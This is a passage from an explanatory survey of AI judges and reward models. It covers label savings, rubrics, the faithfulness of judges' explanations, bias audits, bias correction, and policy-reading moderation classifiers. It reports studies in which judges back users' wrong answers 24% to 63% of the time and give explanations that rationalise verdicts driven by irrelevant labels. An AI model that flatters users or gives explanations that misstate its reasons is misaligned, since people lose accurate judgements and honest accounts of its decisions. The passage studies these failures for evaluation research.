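The condition roughly means that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at its task. A more accurate judge can save more labels, and if it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from half of the labels to three quarters. Dorner and colleagues say this can happen when judging is much easier than doing the task, when the model under test is weak, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. In their tests on multiple-choice questions, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts could have saved more than half of the labels only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

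Their condition doesn't cover comparisons between two equally good models, where each wins half the time, but the general limit of ρ² still applies. If the judge is equally accurate whichever model wins, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy. The table applies this to some judges from earlier sections, as if each were comparing two such models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Most labels it could save |
|---|---|---|
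| Claude Fable 5 on AI safety proposals | 60% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Reddit stories | 73% | 21% |
| Trained judge on Reddit stories | 78% | 31% |
| Any judge that saves half of the labels | 85% | 50% |

When quality can't be fully put into words, a developer who wants to measure small differences between models still needs most of the human labels, whichever kind of judge they use. But a judge that is right 78% of the time can still be very useful for picking the best of 20 drafts, which doesn't require such precise measurement.

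### Whether people can read the standard

Many developers prompt a judge because they want to see how it works. That could mean reading its standard, finding out why it gave a particular verdict, or correcting it when it is wrong. A developer may be able to do one of these but not the others.

Anyone who has a prompted judge's prompt can read its rubric. Dhole (2026) argues in *RubricRAG* that a single score rarely explains what an answer lacks, whereas a rubric breaks quality into criteria that people can check. But the most useful rubrics are also the most expensive. When Dhole tested physicians' criteria on medical questions, rubrics written for each question were best at separating good answers from bad ones. Judges often marked both answers as meeting the more general criteria, which produced ties. The bad answers had been written to fit rubrics for unrelated questions, so real mistakes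 would probably be harder to catch than these.

Writing a rubric for every question takes an expert a long time, and models cannot yet fully replace experts at this task. When Dhole asked Qwen3-14B to write rubrics without any examples, they matched the physicians' rubrics poorly. The model's rubrics improved when the prompt included physicians' rubrics for similar questions.

A readable rubric shows only what the judge was told to do. Bagaria and colleagues found that their small judge often kept its verdict after they reversed a criterion. They also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, and these did better than chance. That could happen even if the judge applied its criteria properly, because few answers meet a demanding criterion and its wording may show that it is demanding. The reversal tests are better evidence that the judge was ignoring its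 instructions.

A scalar judge has no written standard. Its developer can read the labels it was trained on, but they don't fully determine its scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open-weight reward models and found significant differences in the human values their scores favoured. It traced these differences partly to the language models the judges were built from. Developers who use the same labels but start from different language models could therefore end up with judges that favour different answers.

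### Whether a judge's reasons explain its verdict

Unlike a scalar judge, a generative judge gives reasons, but they may not be what decided its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by changing information that should not affect the verdict. A language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and five small open-weight judges compared them. Sometimes the prompt labelled one paraphrase as a language model's work and the other as an older program's. The researchers also swapped these labels or replaced them with meaningless badges.

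Even when swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, it could affect the explanation. About 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's used language that fitted the label, compared with at most about 10% for the other three judges. (Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed a great deal overall. But on their scale the figures would mean that the old and new explanations were close to opposites, which is hard to believe of two explanations for the same verdict.)

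In another test, the judges saw the wrong labels first and then the right ones. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries stayed the same.

Tapwal and colleagues then had the judge collect evidence before choosing. It writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, scores the summaries using only those notes, then picks a winner. With this method, verdicts changed only 5% to 22% of the time after the labels were corrected. Part of the improvement probably comes from ties. Without labels, these judges rated 82% to 94% of pairs equal, while judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did.

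Simply telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency was not enough. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the judges were more likely to favour it if given this instruction than if asked for a direct verdict, and 48% to 70% of their explanations echoed the padding, for instance by praising its detail. The experiment reports no margins of error and covers only summaries and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger judges may do better. But it shows that a well-organised explanation can be a rationalisation.

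A judge can give a true reason for its verdict and still mislead the writer. Suppose it rejects a condolence note that gets the dead man's name wrong and also complains about money he owed. If the judge cites only the wrong name, the writer could fix it and the note would still fail. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies this problem in models' explanations of why they denied a request. When there are several independent grounds for denial, fixing only the one the model cites doesn't change the decision. Such explanations are also harder to test, because removing any one ground leaves the verdict the same, which makes it look as if none of them mattered.

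### How to find a reward model's hidden preferences

A scalar judge gives a score without an explanation, but researchers can edit an output and see how the score changes. To test whether anecdotes raise scores, for example, they can add one to a low-scoring condolence note and remove one from a high-scoring note. If the first note's score rises and the second's falls, anecdotes probably do raise scores, provided that the edits changed little else.

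*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest such explanations. Given two answers that a reward model has scored, the language model proposes features that might explain the difference in scores. A separate step tests each feature by editing both answers. Features that pass both tests become good examples for further training, and the others become bad ones.

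This worked better than asking a general model, but it was far from reliable. For three reward models, 41% to 48% of the best explainers' suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for particular biases. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a model's preference led to a mistake.

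| Possible bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare a wrong answer with a short or long version of the right one | All five judges were affected, in different directions |
| Confidence | Add an expression of doubt to the right answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Position | Move the right answer within a list | Results varied by 2% to 28% |
| Flattery | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | Judges backed the user 24% to 63% of the time |
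| Style | Check whether scores depend on how typical a text is of particular models | Weak correlations, about 0.1 on average |

For the flattery test, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the judge had answered correctly without the user's suggestion, so agreeing with the user was a real mistake, not a reasonable response to uncertainty. In the length results, the oldest judge preferred long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one.

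These tests find only biases that somebody has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that a leading reward model often favoured answers with made-up content or redundant spacing, which few people would have thought to test for.

An audit also has to check whether people share the judge's preference, since favouring longer answers isn't a fault if readers want them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared trained models' preferences with people's for features such as flattery, padding and vagueness. On average, these features correlated positively with the models' preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

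Tests like these also work on prompted judges, since they need only the judge's output. A scalar judge is often easier to audit this way because it is cheap to run thousands of times and its score can show small changes.

### Whether developers can correct an error

With a prompted judge, a developer can try to correct an error by adding a sentence to the prompt. This takes minutes but may not work. The rubric for *TASTE* included an instruction not to dwell on how well a research proposal answered its question, but several models did so anyway. The developer therefore has to test each correction on labelled examples.

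The usual way to correct a trained judge is to train it further. He and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already judged and added a suspected source of bias, such as a superficial feature, to the losing answer. They kept only the pairs in which the original winner was still better, then trained the reward model on them. For condolence notes, this would mean adding an irrelevant measurement to the worse note and training the judge to still prefer the other one. The method made reward models harder to exploit and mostly preserved their general accuracy.

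Some errors can be corrected without retraining, if the developer has access to the judge's weights. Fein and colleagues ran the same questions with long and short answers and recorded the judge's internal state, which is a list of numbers, just before it produced a score. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with length, which they scaled to a length of 1 and then removed:

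new state = state − (state · direction) × direction

The dot product measures how far the state points in that direction. This edit reduced the correlation between length and score for the oldest judge from 0.61 to 0.07 on a general test. Average accuracy across the five judges fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Similar edits reduced the biases for confidence and position, but not the bias for flattery. Every edit that made a judge less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer either made it less likely to agree with a right one too or caused other problems. The judge's preference for agreement seems to be hard to separate from information it uses to judge answers.

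Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several superficial features that tend to occur together and each partly indicate quality. If a developer penalises length, a model trained against the judge may rely on another of these features instead. The paper also cites earlier results in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

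### Written policies and trained classifiers in content moderation

Companies that moderate online content face this choice at a very large scale. They usually train a classifier on thousands of posts that people have marked as safe or unsafe. The classifier is quick and cheap to run, but its input never includes the policy behind the labels, so the company has to retrain it when the policy changes.

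As an alternative, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that read a written policy along with the content, then give a verdict and their reasoning. A games forum could give them a policy about cheating and change it the same afternoon. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for these models, which developers could adopt without training anything (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

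These models take their standard from a prompt, but they are also trained judges. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models to apply policies, using an approach it had developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. The table gives results from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). The first column counts an answer as correct only if the model is right about every policy in the prompt. The other columns show F1 on two sets of labelled messages.

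| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The scores in the first column look low partly because the measure is strict. A model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time. Extra training made the 120-billion-parameter model much better at following written policies and put it slightly ahead of GPT-5 Thinking. This suggests that a developer can use labels to teach a judge to follow instructions and still keep the standard in writing.

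But OpenAI also says, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially for complex risks. If OpenAI is right, labels can improve accuracy even in moderation, where the standard is supposed to be written down. It recommends policy-reading models like gpt-oss-safeguard when a risk is new or changing, when there are too few examples to train a classifier, or when a good explanation matters more than speed.

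OpenAI warns that the models' reasoning can include made-up content, such as wording that doesn't match the policy they were given. A moderator who wants to know why a post was removed should therefore check the reasoning against the policy.

Reading a policy for every post also takes a lot of computing power. For some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it reduces this load by running small classifiers first and sending only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner.

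With the invented prices from the break-even example, a classifier that passed on 5% of posts would cut the average cost from $0.02 to about $0.00245, a saving of 88%. But the second judge never receives anything the classifier misses, so OpenAI sets its classifiers to catch nearly everything relevant, even if they also pass on many harmless posts.
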